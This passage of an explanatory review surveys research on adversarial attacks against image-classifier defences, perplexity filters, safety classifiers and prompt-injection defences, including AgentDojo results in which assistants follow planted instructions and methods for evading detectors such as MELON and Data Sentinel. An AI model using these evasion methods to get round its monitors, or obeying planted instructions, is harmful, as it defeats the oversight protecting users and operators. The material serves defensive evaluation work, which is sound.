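| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
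| Cleaning the image with a generative model | Repeated calculation | 46% | 9% |

An attack that averages over many random choices reduced the accuracy of the resizing defence to zero, although the defence's designers had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The partially broken defence replaced each digit image with a similar one from a generative model, and the attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used *adversarial training*, which means training the classifier on attack images with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness claimed for either. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by at most 0.031. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*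 (2026) still describes adversarial training as a defence that is robust in practice but reduces ordinary accuracy and works only against the kinds of change used in training.

This casts doubt on SafetyNet's evaluation but doesn't directly refute SafetyNet, which neither the 2018 study nor its 2020 successor re-tested. Lu and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of their detector, and admitted that smoothing could misrepresent the real one. They appear to have used the smoothed version both to compute the detector's output and to find the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues did this with two other defences, the attack became useless against one and many times weaker against the other.

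Lu and colleagues also considered an attack that searches for an image with the same code as a normal one, but argued that the search is intractable because images that share a code may lie in disconnected regions. This means the search isn't guaranteed to succeed, but PGD isn't guaranteed to succeed against ordinary classifiers either, and it usually does.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

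By 2020, most designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. They write that almost all of them had an adaptive test, though their case studies describe three that had none. They broke all thirteen with techniques that other researchers had already published.

One defence combined several networks, trained to differ in how they rank the wrong answers. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy, using several attacks that ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack a little at a time:

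| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

A different attack starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original image. The original attacks failed because they hadn't finished, so none of these changes required insight into the defence.

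Another defence reported almost 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could be that accurate and the attack must have been failing. The designers thought it was working because accuracy fell as the allowed change grew. The attack actually failed because a chain of mathematical functions in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary functions, changed the attack's objective and made repeated attempts. Their attack reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% at a pixel limit of 0.031.

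Some designers wrote an attack for their own defence but built it badly. One defence blended each input with other images before classifying it. Its designers ran PGD several times against the same image and averaged the results, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack, and accuracy under attack fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network had 42.5% accuracy without blending, so nearly all of the remaining robustness came from its adversarial training.

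That was typical of the thirteen defences. In most cases, Tramèr and colleagues could reduce accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. They argue that a designer needs a strong adaptive test to show that the ideas behind a defence have value, but they don't claim that the ideas behind these thirteen are worthless. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between the results of original and adaptive tests of language-model defences.

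### Passing the wrong test

AutoAttack, the best-known attempt to automate robustness testing, also dates from 2020. It runs several different attacks on an image classifier and has no settings to tune, which protects against mistakes such as a badly chosen step size. It has become the standard benchmark. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when the correct class no longer has the highest score.

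*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a type of defence for which standard attacks are the wrong test. The defence gives the classifier twice as many outputs as there are classes, so that each real class has a *dummy* partner. During training, the classifier learns to put a normal cat picture in "cat" and an attacked cat picture in "dummy cat". The system then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" in its final answer.

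Here is an example with invented scores:

| Output | Original image | After a standard attack | After a tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Dummy cat | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Dummy dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final answer | cat | cat | dog |

The standard attack, AutoAttack, lowers the score for "cat" and stops when another output scores higher. Because of the training, that output is usually "dummy cat", which the system reports as "cat". The final answer is then still correct, so an evaluator who scores final answers records the attack as a failure.

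In symbols, let z be the list of scores, y the correct class and y′ its dummy partner. AutoAttack looks for

z_y < the highest score among all other outputs

but the final answer is wrong only if

max(z_y, z_y′) < the highest score among outputs other than y and y′

Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both y and y′, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher. The weight shifts gradually, so both always keep some. They tested the attack against dummy classes combined with three forms of adversarial training, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

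| Images and training method | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | Tailored attack, 100 steps | Tailored attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

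CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. Against the first defence, the tailored attack was more effective in three steps than AutoAttack was in 4,900. More computing power would not have helped AutoAttack much, because it was optimizing the wrong objective.

The attack's inventors reported these figures. A chart in the same paper shows somewhat different figures for the first row, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer tailored attack, but the drop is about 30 percentage points in both cases. The defence retains some robustness, but possibly less than adversarial training alone would provide. The adversarially trained classifier in the 2018 study kept 47% accuracy at nearly the same pixel limit, although it was a different network and faced different attacks.

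### What can a real attacker be expected to know?

Real attackers may not know that a system uses dummy classes, and they rarely have the parameters needed to compute its gradients, so a designer might object that this kind of test is unfair. Athalye and colleagues accept that a designer can assume some secrecy, but they argue that any convincing test should at least let the attacker query the network and know its architecture and training method. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps.

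An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute, attack it, and try the result on the real system. Carlini and Wagner tested this by giving half the training data to the defender and half to the attacker. Against a classifier trained to recognise attacks as an extra class, the transferred images succeeded 98% of the time. The average change was 5.3 on their scale, compared with 5.1 for a transfer attack on an undefended classifier and 2.26 for an attacker with full access to the defended one. Withholding the parameters therefore more than doubled the change required, but the detector added almost nothing. Against the density detector on handwritten digits, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access.

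Those attackers had good substitute models, trained in the same way on similar data, and no fixed limit on the size of the change. When the detector was a separate component, they also had full access to the classifier. Transfer attacks are much less reliable without these advantages. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside, and that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. If a designer claims 40% accuracy under attack, a transfer attack that leaves accuracy at 60% can't refute the claim, because it might get the same result even if the defence did nothing.

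An attacker can make up for more of the missing knowledge by querying the real system repeatedly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attack that uses only the final label can do as well as one with gradients if it runs for long enough. Such an attacker might not need to know about dummy classes, because the system reports "dummy cat" as "cat" and the attack would continue until the reported label was wrong. Yu and colleagues report no such attack, so we don't know how many queries it would take.

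Queries work less well when the system's answers are random, since the attacker can't easily tell whether a small change helped or the answer changed by chance. An attacker also learns little by querying a detector that silently flags inputs for later review. The operator can also count queries, limit them or close the account, but has no such control over steps the attacker runs on their own computer. An operator who relies on such limits should test them with an attacker who knows the defence but has only the permitted number of queries.

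## What happened to perplexity filters once attacks were written in fluent text?

Most of the broken defences described so far guarded image classifiers. Perplexity filters, which guard chatbots, went through a similar cycle between 2023 and 2026. Their first results were nearly perfect, the first adaptive attack struggled, and later ones succeeded. Many *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a safety-trained model to do what it would normally refuse) are also ordinary prose, so they can get past the filters without being designed to.

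### Scoring a prompt

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over all n tokens. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

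A filter can score the whole prompt, or it can score a short window of tokens at a time and flag the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. The window may move one token at a time or one chunk at a time. In the invented example below, ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/10, garbled ones 1/10,000, and very predictable ones 1/2.

| Prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest 10-token window |
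|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary tokens | 10 | 10 |
| The same, plus 10 garbled tokens | 40 | 10,000 |
| The same, plus 350 very predictable tokens | 2.9 | 10,000 |

With a threshold of 20, both filters flag the second prompt. The padding in the third prompt brings its average below that of the harmless prompt, so the whole-prompt filter accepts it. The windowed filter still finds the garbled stretch.

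### The garbled suffixes of 2023

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in response to attacks like greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and swaps the suffix's tokens, guided by gradients, until the model starts to comply. The objective doesn't reward readability, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

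Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of these strings the same year. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). Alon and Kamfonas proposed a perplexity threshold, with a second classifier that also used the prompt's length to reduce false alarms. They acknowledged that the method fails on jailbreaks written by people.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-prompt and windowed filters with five small open chatbots. They set each threshold at the highest score in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter accepted all of them. This threshold makes sense if the chatbot's training leads it to refuse plain requests and the filter only has to catch the suffixes that defeat that training. The whole-prompt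 filter missed at most 1% of the GCG attacks on any model, and the windowed filter missed none.

Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Their adaptive attack minimised

(1 − w) × (attack loss) + w × (perplexity loss)

where the attack loss is low when the model complies and w sets the importance of low perplexity. As w increased, the attack soon became less effective than the harmful request with no suffix at all. At the largest weight that still left a workable attack, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

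Shortening the suffix helped the attacker:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate, ignoring the filter | Share passing a 10-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 17% |
| Half | 52% | 32% |
| Quarter | 34% | 27% |

A short suffix shares its window with ordinary words, which lower the window's score. In the invented example, using five garbled tokens instead of ten would lower the highest window score from 10,000 to about 316. The table doesn't show how often attacks succeeded on both measures at once. For the half-length attacks, that rate could be from 0% to 32% if both columns count the same attempts.

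Jain and colleagues attributed the attack's trouble to the difficulty of optimizing text, and expected that an attacker working with images could easily satisfy both goals. They limited their conclusion to the optimizers available at the time. That caution was justified because they had tested only a weighted penalty, which can also stall on images, and had not tested a search with rejection.

The filter also flagged many harmless prompts. On ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt version flagged an average of 6% and the windowed version 9%, with a high of 16% when one of the chatbots did the scoring. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false positives to block every flagged prompt outright. They suggested using a high score to trigger another defence, such as paraphrasing the prompt, or to help identify malicious users.

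### Forbidding one word

Tests of jailbreak defences usually require a judgement of whether an answer is harmful, and that judgement can be wrong. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found that the classifier used by HarmBench, a common safety benchmark, rejected 64.3% of one chatbot's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. If an attack succeeds in such a test, the defence may have failed, or the defender and the judge may have used different definitions of "harmful".

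Kim and colleagues removed this ambiguity by defining an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. A text search can then check answers and label training data without error. Because the defender and the tester use the same definition, the attacker can't exploit a gap between them, and any answer containing the word is a failure to enforce the definition.

Three chatbots trained to avoid a particular word never used it in their answers to 285 test questions that invited it. Adding GCG suffixes to the prompts made them use it at least 96.5% of the time. The next defence, a whole-prompt perplexity filter with its threshold set at the highest perplexity among the natural test prompts, blocked all of the original suffixes.

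The adaptive attack added a long stretch of innocuous, predictable text to the prompt, as in the third row of the invented example. It didn't have to make the suffix more fluent. The table shows how often the trained chatbot and filter together prevented the word.

| Chatbot | Natural questions | GCG suffix | Suffix with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
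| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |

Almost all the padded prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt. Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop the attack, which is too broad a claim because they tested only whole-prompt perplexity. A filter that scored the prompt in windows would still detect the garbled suffix. A filter that flagged unusually low scores could also have caught the padded prompts, at least until the attacker used less padding.

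The simple definition limits the result in another way. An operator could enforce this rule perfectly by searching the chatbot's answers for the word, but no such search exists for harm. A defence that passed the purple test might therefore still fail on harder definitions. But a filter that fails the test has a basic problem, which Kim and colleagues traced to the filter examining the input when the rule concerns the output. An attacker can exploit any gap between the two.

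### Making every attack obey the filter

By this time, researchers were comparing jailbreaks that produced gibberish with others that produced readable prose, and each came with its own measures of success. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) proposed a single rule for all of them, under which an attack counts only if its perplexity stays below a fixed threshold in every window of eight tokens.

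The score comes from counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text, so it doesn't depend on which chatbot the attacker targets. An *n-gram* is a run of n tokens, and this model uses pairs. If "peanut" occurs 1,000 times and "butter" follows it 400 times, the probability of "butter" after "peanut" is 0.4. Adding one to each count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. Computing the score takes only a table lookup, and anyone can see which pairs raised it.

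The filter's perplexity threshold was 38,276, which accepts 99.9% of natural text. This is very lenient, because assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. The filter therefore accepts even some text to which the model assigns a lower probability than uniform guessing would.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten chatbots, using 300 harmful requests. They then adapted each attack to reject candidates that failed the filter, as in the constrained search described earlier. The table gives average attack success rates.

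| Attack | How it produces the prompt | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token swaps inside a fixed template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided token swaps in a suffix | 28% | 0.9% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary rewriting of a preamble | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another language model | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix built from probable next tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |

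(The paper prints 9% for GCG with the filter, but its own figures for the ten models average 0.9%.)

After being adapted to the filter, the two strongest original attacks were again the strongest, ahead of three attacks designed to produce readable text. A tester who used only the original versions would conclude that the filter had stopped both. The filter did reduce the best attack's success rate, most of all on Llama 2 7B, where it fell from 82% to 63%.

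These figures depend on the HarmBench classifier, the same judge that Kim and colleagues criticised, but it did better here. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand, and the classifier agreed with them on 92%. It missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of the other answers as successful, so its errors are much smaller than the jump from 0% to 82%.

The adapted attacks were still gibberish rather than fluent text, but the search had replaced rare pairs with more common ones. On Llama 2 7B, this lowered the best attack's typical score from about 12 million to 36,045, just 6% below the threshold. Llama 2's own perplexity for the same text was still about 56,000.

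### Robust, or only expensive?

Boreiko and colleagues also attacked the windowed filter that had resisted GCG in 2023, which uses the target model's own perplexity. With 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, their best attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time with either this filter or the n-gram filter. The same prompts also passed a whole-prompt filter. Compared with no filter, the attack used about 1.5 times as much computation against the n-gram filter and about seven times as much against the one that uses the model's own perplexity.

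This shows that attackers can combine low perplexity with a working jailbreak, but it doesn't directly refute the 2023 result, because the later study used a stronger attack and a much looser filter. Its thresholds accepted 99.9% of natural text, while the windowed filter in the earlier study flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions.

A stricter threshold helps. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the n-gram threshold until the filter accepted 95% of natural text, the best attack succeeded on only about 25% of the same 50 requests. A better search might raise that rate, and they left finding the optimal adaptive attack to future research.

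The two teams disagree about how to treat the computation an attack requires. Jain and colleagues would limit an attacker by computing budget, since GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical image attack. On this view, a defence that multiplies the computation required is useful even if it can be broken. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a filter that does this creates a false sense of security, because testers with a limited computing budget may stop before they find the attacks that work.

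Both points can be true, since extra computation can deter a real attacker and also mislead a tester. But a sevenfold increase is modest, and only the first attacker needs the extra computation. As Boreiko and colleagues note, copying a finished jailbreak from a public list requires none.

### Prose that passes without trying

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences that act on a chatbot's input, including a perplexity filter. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases, and ran them on six open models. Nobody had optimized the prompts against the filter. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which covered five thresholds, and 346 of those records were successful jailbreaks.

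The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts tested on six models at five thresholds, so they are not 3,000 separate attacks. If no prompt exceeds the lowest threshold, the results at the other four follow. The success rates for each model also imply that 260 of the 346 successes came from one model, Granite 4.1, while two of the six had none.

It is also hard to judge the filter from the zero. The audit defines its attacks partly by their ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter could hardly have caught them. The audit reports no test of the same detector on garbled suffixes, which would have shown whether it could fire at all. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered another 803 records, so "never fired" applies only to the perplexity filter.

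The n-gram study fills part of this gap because it ran one filter on both kinds of attack. The filter reduced GCG's success rate from 28% to 0.9% but left PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in prose, at 13%. The original version of PAIR didn't take the filter into account either. These results and Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 warning make the audit's main conclusion credible, even though the audit's own test is weak.

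These prompts have low perplexity by accident, while the adapted suffixes have it because a search rejected everything above the filter's threshold. Lowering the threshold would block suffixes that scored just below the old one and force the attacker to search again under a tighter limit. Fluent jailbreaks score like ordinary requests, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block much of the harmless traffic.

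### What the filter is still good for

A perplexity filter can easily remove garbled suffixes that an attacker has copied from elsewhere or produced with an unmodified tool. In the n-gram study, it reduced the success of the two strongest unadapted attacks to almost nothing while rejecting about one in 1,000 pieces of natural text. An attacker who knows about the filter has to do more work and succeeds somewhat less often.

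The low rate of false alarms holds only for text similar to the text used to set the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues built their filter from a mainly English collection and then translated the 300 harmful requests into other languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. They describe these rates as relatively low, but an operator with German or Finnish users could not use the filter to block prompts.

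It is safer to use perplexity as Jain and colleagues suggested, by sending high-scoring prompts for further checks. A low score should not exempt a prompt from those checks, because the score does not indicate what the user is requesting. To catch a fluent jailbreak, a detector has to analyze the content, as a safety classifier does.

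## How do safety classifiers for language models hold up against adaptive attacks?

Unlike perplexity filters, safety classifiers analyse content, but they are neural networks, and an attacker can search for inputs that they score wrongly.

The broadest test of this is a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which tested 12 defences for language models. Four are filters, which are safety classifiers that look for prompt injection. Of the others, three add wording to the prompt, three retrain the model, and two run a hidden check.

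### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks use a loop like the text search described earlier. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended system and builds the next batch from the best. Nasr and colleagues used four ways of producing candidates:

- Gradients suggest which words to change. This needs white-box access and was the least reliable method.
- A language model writes candidates, and reinforcement learning adjusts that model towards the kinds of text that score well.
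- A language model rewrites the best earlier candidates, with no further training.
- People write candidates by hand.

If the score records only success or failure, every early attempt gets zero and the search has no way to rank them. In the rewriting attack, a second language model therefore rated each attempt's progress from 1 to 10. When the target was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's decision and confidence score, and could use them to steer the search towards text that the filter accepted.

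A progress score can also mislead the attacker. In the reinforcement-learning attack on one defence, repeating a phrase many times raised the score, but only because language models tend to continue a repetition.

### Defences that are not filters

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office and travel tasks with tools such as email. Some of the material the assistant reads contains planted instructions, and the attack succeeds if the assistant follows them. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on four defences.

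| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted part of the prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's designers reported the 2% figure. Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack rates themselves, using a single standard template with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The template succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, so Spotlighting had done little even against a known attack.

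Adaptive attacks also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds wording optimised to prevent jailbreaks. They succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which also relies on training. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

MELON is the clearest example of a detector whose statistic an attack has to preserve, in this case the overlap between the assistant's actions in two runs. The first run uses the user's request, and the second replaces it with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the assistant takes any of the same actions in both runs, the planted text must have caused them, and MELON flags an attack.

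With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because the search happened to find text that worked only in the real run. An attacker who knew how MELON works searched for such text deliberately and succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have given little protection.

Data Sentinel, the other hidden check, prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the input. If the model fails to repeat the key, the input has probably overridden that instruction. The designers reported that almost no attacks escaped detection. Nasr and colleagues optimised their attack so that the separate model still repeated the key while the target model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attack always evaded the check, and the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as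 well as an undefended model.

### The four filters

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth filter, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The table shows attack success rates with two assistants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The last column is the share of benchmark tasks that the Gemini assistant completed.

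| Filter | Gemini, fixed template | Gemini, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never succeeded, even without a filter. A developer who tested a new filter this way could report a 0% attack success rate even if the filter had no effect.

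The Gemini columns are more informative. PIGuard stopped the fixed template completely, while PromptGuard and Model Armor barely affected it. Against the adaptive attack, PIGuard was again the strongest, but it still let 71% of attacks through. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 74% to 39%, so its threshold was too strict for most uses. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such a filter would keep its advantage at an acceptable false positive rate. (The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks, because that filter mistook the data the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it.)

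GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini with every filter. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a bigger budget could close the gap, but they did not test this.

Many of the successful attack texts resembled routine workplace notices. A notice telling staff to delete a temporary file may be legitimate or planted, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. The filter scores the text without that context, so a threshold low enough to catch the planted notice would also flag many real ones. Perplexity filters have the same problem with fluent jailbreaks.

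### What human testers added

More than 500 people took part in an online competition, with $20,000 in prizes, to plant instructions in AgentDojo. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defences were in use.

In 29 scenarios, the people and the automated search attacked the same system. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

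Most submissions failed. In the PromptGuard challenge, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the assistant. Success rates were often higher with the filter than without it, probably because of differences in who took part and how hard they tried, since a filter is unlikely to make an attack easier. An evaluator who looked only at the share of submissions blocked could have judged some of these systems secure, even though at least one attack succeeded against each of them.

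### When a second classifier disagrees

Another approach compares two classifiers and raises an alarm when their scores differ too much. An attack designed to fool one may leave the other's score high. In Leong's test, the main classifier was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model, and GCG attacks on 100 prompts produced 49 inputs that got past it. When Leong gave those inputs to Llama Guard, its scores were usually still high.

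The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean inputs. The optimised suffixes set off the alarm on 37 of the 49 inputs (75.5%), compared with 6 (12.2%) for random suffixes of the same length.

Leong concludes that the alarm responds to the attack and not to gibberish in general. That is right, but the contrast is partly a result of how he chose the inputs. He selected the 49 attacked inputs because they had fooled the main classifier, so any second classifier that still recognised the harmful request would disagree with it. A random suffix usually fools neither classifier, so the two agree. This agreement is not a problem for an operator, because the main classifier still blocks those prompts.

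A second classifier built on the same small model as the first caught 46 of the 49, more than Llama Guard did. Together they caught 48. So the first and second classifiers didn't need different architectures, at least against an attacker who had optimised against only one of them.

Leong sorts attackers into four levels by what they know:

| What the attacker knows | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Only the main classifier | Two extra classifiers together flagged 48 of 49 |
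| That a second classifier exists, but not its parameters | The best single extra classifier flagged 46 of 49 |
| Both sets of parameters, and tries to lower both scores | 11 of 20 ended with both scores below 0.5 |
| Both sets of parameters, and also penalises disagreement | 6 of 20 ended with both scores below 0.5 |

The top two rows cover the same 49 attacked inputs, so the difference between them comes from the number of extra classifiers, not the attacker's knowledge. The bottom two rows use larger classifiers, saved at different points in a single training run. Some prompts scored below 0.5 before the attack. Both classifiers originally flagged 13 prompts, and the attack that lowered both scores at once succeeded on 6 of them.

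Oddly, of the two attackers who know both sets of parameters, the one who takes more care to avoid detection did worse. The reason is the penalty. If f_A is the main classifier's score and f_B the second's, this attacker minimises

f_A + λ(f_B − f_A)²

with λ = 2. Suppose that f_B stays at 1 whatever the attacker tries. The objective then has these values:

| f_A | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|
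| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.375 |

The objective is lowest at f_A = 0.75, where the main classifier still flags the input. In general, the attack stalls when the gap between the scores reaches 1/(2λ). In the experiment, 9 of the 14 failed attacks ended with f_A between 0.745 and 0.758.

To evade both classifiers, the attacker must also lower the second classifier's score, f_B. This search was poorly suited to that because it used only the main classifier's gradient to propose changes, and used f_B only to rank them. The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence for the defence. The same kind of stalled penalty made some image detectors look robust. In a repeat with another pair of classifiers, only 3 of 10 attacks failed.

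Leong also tried an attack that rewrites harmful prompts in ordinary prose. A language model produced up to 20 versions of each of 30 prompts, using the main classifier's score as feedback. Only one prompt had a version that scored below the threshold, at 0.47. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model used as a second judge, gave that version the highest possible harm score.

The search was short, so this result may overstate resistance to fluent attacks. The experiment used 6% of its intended budget of 100 versions each of 100 prompts. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the four filters with Gemini as the assistant, the median successful attack needed between 21 and 46 queries, so stopping at 20 would have missed at least half of their successes. Their task may also have been easier, because a planted instruction can look innocent, whereas a harmful request has to keep enough of its meaning to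 get a harmful answer.

### General-purpose models as the second judge

General-purpose language models can also serve as the second classifier. GPT-4o mini flagged 83.7% of the 49 attacked prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. Across 20 such models, the average harm score was nearly the same with and without the optimised suffix, which suggests that the models responded to the request itself.

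Some failures don't show up in the average. In 59 of 980 combinations of prompt and model, the suffix lowered the score from above 0.5 to below 0.5, although nobody had optimised it against that model. For any one prompt, this happened with at most 8 of the 20 models.

Disagreement is also a weak indicator of harm when neither classifier has been fooled. In another of Leong's tests, two general-purpose models both recognised most of 50 harmful prompts, but their disagreement flagged only one. The alarm would also miss an attack that fools both models, so an operator still needs the individual scores.

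A model that reasons before answering can fail to return a score if the operator limits the length of its output too tightly, because the reasoning uses up the allowance. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with optimised suffixes. Leong's software recorded each missing score as 1, the highest harm score. If the default had been 0, the system would have accepted everything that produced an empty answer.

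### Distance from ordinary activity

Most safety classifiers learn from examples of harm, so they may miss new kinds of harm. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training detectors only on safe examples, about 206,000 for each language model they studied. The detectors measure how unusual a model's internal activity is at the end of its response.

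They first translate this activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once, and then sort the safe examples into clusters. One version of the statistic is

T(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j for the new input and μⱼ is its average in the nearest cluster. The sum covers only the features that are active most often on safe data. An input scores high if it is far from every familiar kind of safe activity.

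Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on three kinds of input: requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks from eight existing attack methods. The table shows averages over the three for the version above. For comparison, the last column gives results for a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of harm.

| Language model | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection by the trained classifier |
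|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 67.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 42.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 53.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26.4% | 94.2% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the detector missed between about a third and three quarters of the harmful material, despite respectable AUROC values. A more elaborate version, which fits a small model to each cluster, caught 45% to 72%. None of the test material was designed to target this statistic, so the misses were accidental, and an attacker could often evade the detector by reusing an existing attack. An attacker who optimised against the score would start with an advantage, because much harmful material already lies in the accepted range.

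The detector also has trouble with unfamiliar harmless text. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless material to the test, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. Where it fell below 0.5, harmful inputs tended to score as more normal than harmless ones, because the score measures unfamiliarity and the new material was unfamiliar too.

Adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised AUROC to at least 0.96. However, the harmful examples used for the adjustment came from the same collections as those in the test. The improvement shows that a few labelled examples can help a lot in detecting known kinds of harm, but not that the detector would catch the new kinds it was meant for.

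### One set of attacks, eight judges

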